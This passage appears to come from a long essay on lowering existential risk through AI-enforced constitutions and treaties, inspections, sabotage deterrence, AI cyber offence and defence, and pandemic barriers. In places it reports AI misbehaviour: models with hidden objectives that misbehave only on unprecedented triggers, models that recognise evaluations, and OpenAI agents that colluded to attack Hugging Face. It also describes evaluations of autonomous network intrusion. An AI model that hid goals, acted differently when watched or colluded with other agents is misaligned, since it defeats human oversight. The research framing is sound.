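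For the hardest cases, they say, a cautious institution could choose an imperfect but clearly not catastrophic option, then keep its AI systems away from the argument that caused the trouble. It could go further and halt philosophy, or even all technological and social progress. This would make drift very unlikely, but permanent stagnation is one of Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe. A halt on technology might also prevent humanity from leaving Earth before it becomes uninhabitable.

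A more attractive solution is to fix only part of the text. *Living constitutions* (2026), which discusses how a nation should write rules for its own AI models, warns that a constitution that is too fluid loses its function, while one that is too rigid eventually misrepresents society. It proposes relatively fixed commitments on human rights and democracy, with other provisions open to regular revision by the public. Finnveden and his co-authors similarly suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A narrow ban on weapons of mass destruction that left everything else to voters would reduce existential risk with far fewer drawbacks than a complete code of laws. Someone would still have to decide which new inventions the ban covered, and that power could grow.

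### A flaw in every copy

Error correction makes each copy identical to the original, including its mistakes. Reloading the original shows whether later systems have drifted from it, but not whether the original was wrong. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the first AGI misunderstood the constitution, there is still a 2 per cent chance that a million copies all share the misunderstanding. Majority voting doesn't help, because it removes only errors that differ from copy to copy.

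Some flaws in an AI might escape every test. Finnveden and colleagues discuss an AI that behaves well until it sees something its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. They suggest supervising an AI more closely whenever it receives an unprecedented input, and using tools that let supervisors read its internal computations. They think these tools will more likely than not work well eventually, if an institution is willing to pay for AI systems that are easy to interpret. Computer security is their main source of uncertainty about how much control an institution would need, because a hack that would do limited harm in a divided world might cause worldwide problems in a centralised one.

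They also propose having several separate interpreters of the constitution that settle their disagreements before anyone acts on a ruling. This would help most if different teams had built the interpreters in different ways, making them unlikely to share a mistake. But interpreters with different values may disagree about what the constitution requires, and then people would have to trust whatever procedure resolves the dispute.

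### How much of the future this could settle

Rulers could make a constitution permanent in stages. MacAskill describes rulers who first secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the rulers are less likely to lose power in each stage than in the one before. If they had a 10 per cent chance of losing power in every stage, they would have a 35 per cent chance of completing the first ten stages, which take about 10,000 years. If the chance of losing power started at 10 per cent and halved with each stage, they would have about an 81 per cent chance of ruling for ever.

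*Beyond Existential Risk* judges some kind of lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction. MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how uncertain that value is, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of this reduction to come from events other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity, such as AI-enforced institutions and the concentration of power. He also estimates a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid AI-driven progress, will begin within ten years. He says he is not confident that the events he describes will happen.

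Cutting the variance by one third cuts the standard deviation, a more familiar measure of spread, by about 18 per cent. So even on his estimate, most of today's uncertainty about the future would remain at the end of the century.

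## Treaties between rival powers enforced by AI

A permanent world constitution needs a power that dominates all others, and today's great powers would resist one. They could instead sign treaties with each other and have AI enforce them. Shulman's AI police would enforce treaties of this kind, so if he is right, risk could fall without a single ruler.

How much a treaty would reduce existential risk depends on what it covers. On Ord's estimates, a treaty that only ruled out nuclear war would remove 1 chance in 1,000 from a total risk of 1 in 6. Peace would probably reduce the total by more than that, since governments at war take risks with weapons and AI that they would otherwise avoid. Engineered pandemics and unaligned AI account for about 13 percentage points of the total. To remove most of the danger, the treaty would also have to keep dangerous germs and unsafe AI away from private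 laboratories, companies and criminals in every country.

### How a treaty would bind both sides

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that two countries could make a treaty last by the same method a hegemon could use to make a constitution last. They would also need to agree to align every military and police AI or robot in both countries with the treaty, and each side would need to be able to verify this. Drones aligned with the treaty would then refuse a general's order to launch a first strike. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle, once researchers can read an AGI's goals from its weights. Because war and economic conflict waste resources, he expects both sides to want some such treaties, though not necessarily everlasting ones.

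AI enforcement would make treaties harder to leave. An ordinary treaty lasts only as long as each new government wants to keep it. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice, as the treaty allowed. Under MacAskill's scheme, the army would go on obeying the treaty even if a new president announced a withdrawal. Few governments would readily give up final control of their own forces.

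Shulman's phrase "AI police" could also mean a single force that both sides build but neither controls. Each government would have only one set of machines to inspect. But a force strong enough to disarm either country would be the highest authority over weapons everywhere, which is close to what Bostrom calls a singleton. Rivals who want to avoid a common ruler would have to keep separate forces and find ways to inspect each other's.

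### What each side would have to check

A government would need to know that the other side's AI has the right goals, that the model its inspectors examined is the one in use, and that no second army exists outside the treaty.

Researchers have made some progress on checking a model's goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Treaty inspectors would therefore want the weights and training data, but this is the access a rival would be least willing to give, because anyone who holds the weights can copy the model or look for ways to hack it. The auditors were also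 looking for a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model much weaker than an AGI. Models may also behave differently under inspection. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could tell tests from real use far better than chance.

Checking that the right model is running is more of an engineering problem. A computer can reduce a model's weights to a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single weight, and a secure chip could report the fingerprint of whatever model it runs. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways of checking large-scale AI development and use. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. They conclude that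 states could eventually verify compliance, but that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. Their methods are meant for activities that use thousands of advanced chips, whereas MacAskill's treaty would have to cover every armed robot, including those that run on a single chip far from any data centre.

Hidden forces may be easier to detect now than later. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, judge that countries can probably see a good deal of each other's leading AI projects, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this may change. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. A country can also rent chips abroad, so inspectors would have to check data centres in third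 countries. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Even the owner of a system can miss what it does, as OpenAI did when agents it meant to keep apart organised the attack on Hugging Face.

Suppose that one side starts a secret weapons programme once a century, that each programme takes five years, and that half of those that escape detection end in an existential catastrophe. To hold this risk to 0.01 per cent per century, inspectors could miss only one programme in 5,000, which would require an 82 per cent chance of finding it in each of the five years. If AI shortened a programme to one year, they would need a 99.98 per cent chance of finding it in that year. Good inspections would also discourage cheating.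 If they reduced the attempts to one every thousand years, inspectors could miss one in 500 for the same level of risk.

### Treaties with and without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention gives some idea of what can happen when a treaty has no inspectors. In force since 1975, it bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can block action. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Diplomats spent years negotiating a system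 of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Its inspectors watched member states destroy more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in 2023. The convention has been less successful with undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013, and the organisation's investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using sarin and chlorine. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent against a former spy in Salisbury in 2018, which Russia denies. Any member may demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, but no government used this right in the convention's first 25 years.

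The comparison is imperfect, because chemical weapons had lost much of their military value by 1997, and a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. Still, it suggests that inspectors can confirm the destruction of weapons that governments declare but struggle to find those that governments hide. Verification is harder for AI, because burning nerve gas destroys it, whereas a government can delete a model's weights and keep a hidden copy.

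Under both conventions, discovering a violation does not stop it. AI police could help, because an AI inside the offending army could refuse to load the bomb. That protection fails if the offender uses soldiers or machines the treaty never reached, so AI enforcement needs good inspections as much as an ordinary treaty does.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Rival powers might restrain each other without trusting each other's machines. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a state that bids for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. A government would first spy on a rival's projects. It might then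 use covert cyberattacks to ruin a training run and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. The paper argues that the leading AI powers are already in this position because data centres are easy to attack. To make the standoff more stable, it recommends that governments spell out the steps of escalation and build data centres away from cities.

Barnett and Scher call a similar scenario "Threat of Sabotage". It slows AI development and needs little cooperation, but they doubt it is stable. Security must be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing the technology, but weak enough for rival governments to monitor AI development and interfere. If future AI needed far fewer chips, a rival might notice the danger too late.

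Governments also agree less about what counts as an attack in AI development than in nuclear conflict. A missile launch is easy to recognise, while a large training run could be a bid for dominance or an attempt to build a better chatbot. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening a punishment that nobody wants to carry out, whereas sabotage of an AI project has to happen before the rival succeeds. Governments would therefore have to act on uncertain evidence, and the victim might answer with force.

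If this standoff led to a war between great powers once a century on average, and one such war in 20 caused an existential catastrophe, the risk from this source alone would be about 5 per cent per century. Cutting that to 0.01 per cent would require such wars to happen only once in 50,000 years. We cannot infer from the nuclear record whether deterrence is that reliable. The nuclear powers have avoided an all-out war for 77 years since the first Soviet test, but even if the chance of one had been 1 per cent every year, they would have had a 46 per cent chance of avoiding it for that long.

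Deterrence also does not make the AI itself any safer. In an essay published on 22 November 2026, Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, found it "hard to imagine" that people could stay in control of superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A threat to bomb data centres may delay such a system, but the delay is useful only if researchers learn how to make the system safe in that time.

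### Four trajectories compared

Barnett and Scher compare the sabotage scenario with three others. In "Light-Touch", private companies continue developing AI with little government interference. In a "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control AI development everywhere. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries first build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development, and later stop it together until they can resume safely. The ratings in the table are Barnett and Scher's own judgements.

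| Trajectory | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

They consider every trajectory except the halt unacceptably dangerous, largely because they believe humanity will lose control of any superintelligence built soon and probably die out. Someone more hopeful about alignment would lower the ratings in the first column, but the national project would still carry a high risk of war and of a bad lock-in.

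The halt is the only trajectory with no risk rated "high", but it is the hardest to arrange, and Barnett and Scher say it is not a complete strategy. It might last for decades while researchers learn how to build AI safely. During that time it would remove most of the danger from AI, but little of the danger from existing nuclear weapons and none from asteroids. The world would still have to go through the transition to superintelligence afterwards, so the halt could make the time of perils less dangerous but would not end it by itself.

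*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a government that understood the danger of superintelligence would want to join a ban and help enforce it, out of fear for its own people. It notes that even North Korea, which broke international law to build nuclear weapons, has not used them. But North Korea built those weapons because it believed they would protect it, and leaders who see superintelligence as protection might build it for the same reason. Countries would have to agree about the danger before they would all join a ban.

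### How long a balance could last

A balance of power can hold for a long time if attackers gain little by starting a war. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches gave defenders such an advantage until attackers found new methods. He thinks advanced technology might make the advantage permanent, since at technological maturity attackers would have no new methods left to find.

A defensive advantage would protect countries from conquest, but not necessarily humanity from extinction. A country that nobody can invade can still release a germ that crosses its borders or build an AI that escapes, and its secure borders would make it harder for other countries to stop it. A defensive advantage would end the time of perils only if it also worked against germs and hostile software.

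Until technological maturity, each new invention could upset the balance of power between rivals. AI enforcers might handle this better than diplomats, since they could propose amendments within hours and watch every laboratory for new weapons. But the two sides' AIs would have to agree on how the existing treaty applies to the invention, and each government would suspect the other's AI of bias. Settling every such question in advance would require something close to a world constitution.

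A temporary peace does much less for the long future than a lasting one. If a treaty kept the world as safe as in Thorstad's most hopeful case but collapsed after 1,000 years, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would gain about 0.26*v* instead of 160*v*. Such a treaty could support the most hopeful version of the time of perils only if it led to something more durable.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

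Actual diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first dialogue on AI, while President Donald Trump was rejecting such guardrails in public. The next day the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents. Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but the two statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are otherwise almost the same.

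In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. A likely example would be an AI agent that broke into computers in either country. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Such a channel could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not verify anything, because each government would choose what to report.

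Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said AI should stay under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It also reports that Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

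The Shenzhen understanding requires that people can always stop AI systems, whereas MacAskill's treaty requires AI that can sometimes block human orders. The two rules are compatible if an attack needs both a human order and the consent of a treaty-bound AI. But a government that refuses to let AI start a war might also refuse to give it a veto over attacks.

Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but gave no details (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The day before, he had told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). The two positions are consistent only if the guardrails are an agreement between the two countries, which would leave out everyone else who can build advanced AI.

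The United States and China are also still competing. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks fear is a bigger obstacle than any measurable gap, since Chinese models consistently trailed in tests over the past year. If she is right, a bigger lead alone will not make the United States ready to sign a treaty, but reliable inspections might ease the fear. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

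## Attack and defence in software

Standoffs between rivals, like most other kinds of safety, last longer when defence is easier than attack. For most dangers, nobody can yet say whether advanced AI will help attack or defence more. Computer security is the exception, because both sides use AI on a large scale, often the same models, and researchers have measured how well each side does.

### The offence–defence balance

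The offence–defence balance is how easy attacking is compared with defending, at a given level of technology and investment. Strategists first applied the idea to invasions. If a country has to spend $3 million on its army to overcome a neighbour that has spent $1 million, the balance is three to one in the defender's favour.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this ratio can change when both sides spend more. Half a wall along a border hardly slows an invader, who can go round it, so the second half is worth far more than the first. They suggest that if France and Germany had both had twice the resources in 1940, France would probably have defended itself better, because it had left a gap in its fortifications partly to save money.

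Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model invasions and cyberattacks and find the same pattern in both. As both sides spend more, the attacker gains at first by exploiting places the defender has not covered. Beyond some level of spending, the defender has covered nearly everything, and further spending by both sides favours the defender. Better AI tools for finding software flaws have the same effect as bigger budgets.

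Researchers also use the term for other things, such as how much damage attacks do. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions the usefulness of an overall verdict on which side is ahead, since the goal is to help the defence either way. For existential risk, it is more useful to ask whether better AI on both sides leaves attackers with more or less to exploit.

### A program with 100 flaws

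Attackers prize zero-days, which are flaws in a program that its developers don't know about. But a program has a finite number of flaws, and its developers can search it before anyone else has a copy. Once they remove a flaw, nobody can exploit it in the repaired program.

Garfinkel and Dafoe suppose that a program has *N* flaws, that the attacker finds *A* of them at random, and that the developers find *D* of them, also at random, and repair them all. The average number of flaws that only the attacker knows is then

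*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws when both sides always find the same number. In the last two columns, only some of the repairs reach users.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if every repair reaches users | If four repairs in five do | If two in five do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 25 | 19 | 20 | 23 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| 75 | 19 | 30 | 53 |
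| 90 | 9 | 25 | 58 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 60 |

If every repair reaches users, the attacker does best when each side finds half of the flaws. Beyond that point, better search tools help the developers, even when both sides have them. If only four in five repairs reach users, a fifth of the flaws stay open however good the search becomes. If fewer than half of repairs reach users, better search always helps the attacker.

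The original model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that highly optimised tools might lead both sides to the same flaws. This would favour the defender, since developers can repair any flaw they know about. A more serious simplification is that no new flaws appear during the search. Programs keep changing, and they expect the defence to win clearly only if developers find most of their flaws faster than new code adds others. Software flaws are therefore a state risk. AI might make the risk very low, but it would return if people stopped finding and repairing flaws.

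*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) reaches a less hopeful result. In its model, the attacker's AI reduces the value of the defender's AI, and this effect grows as the defender invests more. A defender who starts with an advantage can therefore lose it by investing more. The two results may apply to different kinds of defence. An attacker can learn to evade a system that watches for intruders, but cannot exploit a flaw that has been repaired.

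### AI as an attacker

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures how well they can attack simulated company networks. One of these networks, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to take over completely, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, was the first to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms.

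A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts the following month, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The improvement is probably real, because the newer version also completed a second network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed that one. The first result alone is weaker evidence, since a newer version that was no better would still finish at least three successes ahead about one time in eight by chance.

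AISI also estimates the longest task that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it calculated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

The exact figures are uncertain. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them, so the test can barely measure those models' abilities. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task to keep the results comparable, so the results understate what the models can do.

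AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, which has stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. It expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

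The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, which suggests that it would succeed at least three times in four on this network, but a real network would be different. AISI switched off the safeguards that stop the public versions from helping attackers. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion, and a mistake in setting up the network gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However, AISI regards the results as a minimum, because a larger budget or a human helper might improve them.

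Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that attackers using AI have already targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

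### AI as a repairer

The best controlled evidence on repair comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' AI systems searched 54 million lines of real open-source code where the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 flaws (86 per cent) and repaired 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37 per cent. The teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per task.

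The systems repaired four in five of the flaws they found. These results combine the work of all seven teams, so a developer using only one of the systems would probably have found and repaired fewer flaws. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The teams wrote patches for 11 of these, and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 were in Java programs. Nobody patched the six flaws in C programs.

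In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners early access to a much stronger model, Mythos Preview, to search their own code for flaws. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 by June. In October, CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own search of open-source software found another 5,500. Anthropic surveyed only some of its partners and believes the true impact is at least five times higher. It has since opened the programme to more defenders, but reserves the least restricted access for organisations that test systems such as power grids. It vets these organisations with the US government.

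These figures are for discoveries, and the evidence on repairs is much less encouraging. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public record of the flaws it has found in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that on 2 November the record listed 37,966 findings, 217 of them marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

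Most of those findings are still unchecked. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Garrity counted 5,276 as genuine and distinct, so the 217 fixes cover about 4 per cent of them. Anthropic updates the record only occasionally, so that figure is probably too low. Garrity has separately traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, but even if developers had repaired all of them, that would be only about 8 per cent of the 5,276. If the proportion stayed so low, better search for flaws would help attackers more than defenders.

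Anthropic says the bottleneck is the number of people available to check findings. By October it had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by hand. It has since released a tool that lets the volunteers who maintain open-source programs request a search and check the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed or begun to assess, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor ones.

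Duplicates in the record also rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November. Garrity thinks that the longer a report waits, the more likely it is that someone else will find and fix the flaw first. If he is right, different searchers are already finding the same flaws, as Garfinkel and Dafoe thought might happen with automated tools. That helps developers who repair flaws quickly, but when developers are slow, attackers with similar tools may well know about a flaw while its report is still waiting.

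### How long repairs take

In October 2026 IBM and Red Hat announced that they had found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java software. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that companies running the software are vulnerable until they apply the fixes. The two firms adapt each fix to the older versions their customers still use, so customers can install it without a full upgrade. Everyone else has to wait for the public release.

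An American health research official said in 2025 that health-care organisations took 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. In October 2026 the credit-rating company Moody's found that flaws attackers were already exploiting typically took three months to patch. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours.

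Suppose new code adds ten flaws a year to a program and its developers notice each one immediately. If repairs take 75 days to reach users, about two flaws are open at any time, and if they take 491 days, more than 13 are open. If repairs take one day, a flaw is open on only about ten days a year. Much of the possible gain from AI therefore depends on how quickly organisations install patches, since a hospital that takes a year to install a patch benefits little from AI writing it in 45 minutes.

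Defenders' early access doesn't last long. About a month after Mythos Preview's first results on The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 equalled them with 3 successes in 10 attempts. OpenAI's safeguards may have kept attackers from using that ability, but such skills are likely to spread. According to a commentary for RUSI, a British defence research institute, a Chinese security company has also reported progress with its own system for finding flaws. The commentary predicts that once both sides have comparable tools, the advantage will shift to areas where people can still add something, such as niche skills or help from an insider.

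The advantage that defenders gain at high investment also helps only those who invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) emphasises that leading technology companies will probably invest, but that an organisation that spends nothing on defence gives the advantage to any attacker who spends something. In its forecast to 2027, the NCSC says there will almost certainly be a divide between systems that keep up with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. Large software companies could therefore reach the point where AI favours defence years before hospitals do.

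### Where the analogy fails

Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument applies to another danger only if full protection at one point reliably stops an attack there and the defender can afford to protect every point. They doubt that missile defence meets the second condition, because interceptors interfere with each other. If each interceptor has an even chance of destroying its target and the defender fires two at every incoming missile, a quarter of the missiles get through. That is an average of 2.5 when the attacker fires 10. With ten times as many missiles and interceptors, 25 get through, so under these assumptions more spending on both sides always favours the attacker.

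A single failure can also do more damage when the risk is existential. A company can survive a successful attack, restore its data from backups and repair the flaw, so for most companies, finding 90 out of 100 flaws would be an achievement. But suppose that each flaw known only to the attacker carried a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per century. With nine such flaws, the risk would be almost 9 per cent. To reduce it to 0.01 per cent, the level in Thorstad's most hopeful case, the developers would have to find 99.99 per cent of all flaws against an equally capable attacker.

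Few people think cyberattacks alone could cause human extinction, and Ord's list of risks has no separate entry for them. Even perfectly secure software would therefore directly lower existential risk only a little. It could do more by supporting the other proposals. Robots that enforce a treaty or a constitution can be trusted only if nobody can break into them. Secure software would also make it harder for a hostile AI to take over computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. But it would not help against an AI whose owners had willingly put it in charge.

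*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that some technologies may favour attack even when the defender has the better AI. Its example is a very capable model that cannot find a cure for a poison designed by a somewhat weaker one. If progress slowed and defenders lost their lead, the advantage would depend on the technology itself. Bodies are much harder to protect than software, because nobody can rewrite them to remove a weakness or send the same repair to eight billion people overnight.

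## Protection against engineered pandemics

Human bodies cannot be patched like software, but people can be protected by keeping germs out. The second of Shulman's seven reasons for expecting safety is that cheap, ubiquitous detection, barriers and sterilization will make civilization immune to biological threats. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 for the century, second only to AI among the specific dangers he lists. Complete immunity would lower his estimate of total existential risk from about 17 per cent to about 13. The time of perils cannot end while a danger of that size remains, but removing it would not be enough on its own.

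### Why barriers might be enough

In *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks*, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, Shulman (2020) argues for defences that work against almost any germ, such as genetic sequencing, filters and sterilization. A vaccine works against only one germ or a few, and a determined attacker can make another. People can install the broader defences before an attack, and installing them teaches attackers little, whereas research on stopping every conceivable weapon would first have to identify those weapons. Shulman gives the example of a technology with a 60 per cent chance of doing some amount of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing equal harm. Its expected benefit is only a fifth of the good it might do.

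*The Four Pillars*, a plan that draws on research by Adin Richards and Damon Binder, adds that any germ must enter a body to harm it and spread widely to cause a catastrophe, so people can block and detect it. People are most vulnerable through the air they breathe. They can sterilize food and water, and rich countries have largely beaten waterborne disease, but respiratory diseases still cause pandemics there.

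The barriers do not have to be perfect, because an outbreak dies out when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each infected person would otherwise infect ten others, preventing slightly more than nine in ten infections is enough. The exception is a germ that survives in soil, water and dust, because people would keep catching it from their surroundings and everyone would need reliable protection all the time.

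### Early warning

Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in a sample of sewage or air without first choosing which germ to look for. Tests for specific germs already work. In 2022, sewage tests in London found poliovirus although doctors had reported no cases of paralysis. Sequencing everything to find a new germ is harder, because the germ supplies only a tiny part of the genetic material in sewage. Shulman expects sequencing to become so cheap that single buildings could monitor themselves, for example by testing the water that condenses in air conditioners. He thinks many countries will probably have enough capacity by 2050.

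*The Four Pillars* proposes that an alarm should sound at least a month before most of the world has caught the disease. If infections double every three days, a month is ten doublings, so the alarm has to sound by the time 0.1 per cent of people, about eight million, have caught it. *The Four Pillars* estimates that a first version of the warning system would cost less than $100 million a year. A system a thousand times as sensitive would sound the alarm at about 8,000 infections, only one month earlier.

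The plan also assumes AI will help defenders more than attackers, since checking whether a germ is dangerous should be easier than designing one. It is doubtful that checking is easier if the AI has only a genetic sequence, because the sequence of a wholly new organism may not reveal what it does in the body. But an unknown sequence that becomes twice as common every few days is reason enough to investigate. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the company Radical Numerics says it already has a model that identifies both natural and AI-engineered germs.

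A warning of an outbreak is useful only if people act on it. Shulman's best example is the Italian town of Vò, which tested all its residents early in the COVID-19 pandemic and found 3 per cent infected. Ten days later the figure was 0.3 per cent, and it then fell to zero.

### Masks and clean air

*The Four Pillars* compares five kinds of breathing protection:

| Protection | Share of particles that get through | Price |
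|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | More than 1 in 10 | 5 to 10 cents |
| Disposable N95 mask | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | $0.50 to $1 |
| Reusable rubber respirator | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | $20 to $80 |
| Battery-powered respirator | About 1 in 10,000 | $600 to $2,500 |
| Sealed suit with its own air supply | About 1 in a million | $2,000 to $10,000 |

The plan favours the rubber respirator, which lasts more than ten years in storage and can go six months without a new filter. If two people each wear one that lets through 1 particle in 100 in either direction, only 1 particle in 10,000 gets from one person to the other. Studies suggest that the United States could keep its power, water and hospitals running if 12 to 45 million workers had protection while everyone else stayed at home. Forty million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion. The plan's target of 30 million for less than $500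 million works out at less than $17 each, so it depends on prices falling below the range in the table.

The arithmetic assumes that people keep their respirators on. If each infected person would normally infect 20 others, and one of those 20 infections happens at meals or in bed, the outbreak can continue even if the respirators are perfect. In a trial with about 340,000 adults in Bangladesh during the COVID-19 pandemic, a campaign raised the share of people wearing masks properly from 13 to 42 per cent, and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9 per cent. Most of these masks were much weaker than rubber respirators. *The Four Pillars* predicts that people will take more care when infection means certain death. That is plausible, but they would have less reason to start taking care if the disease killed slowly.

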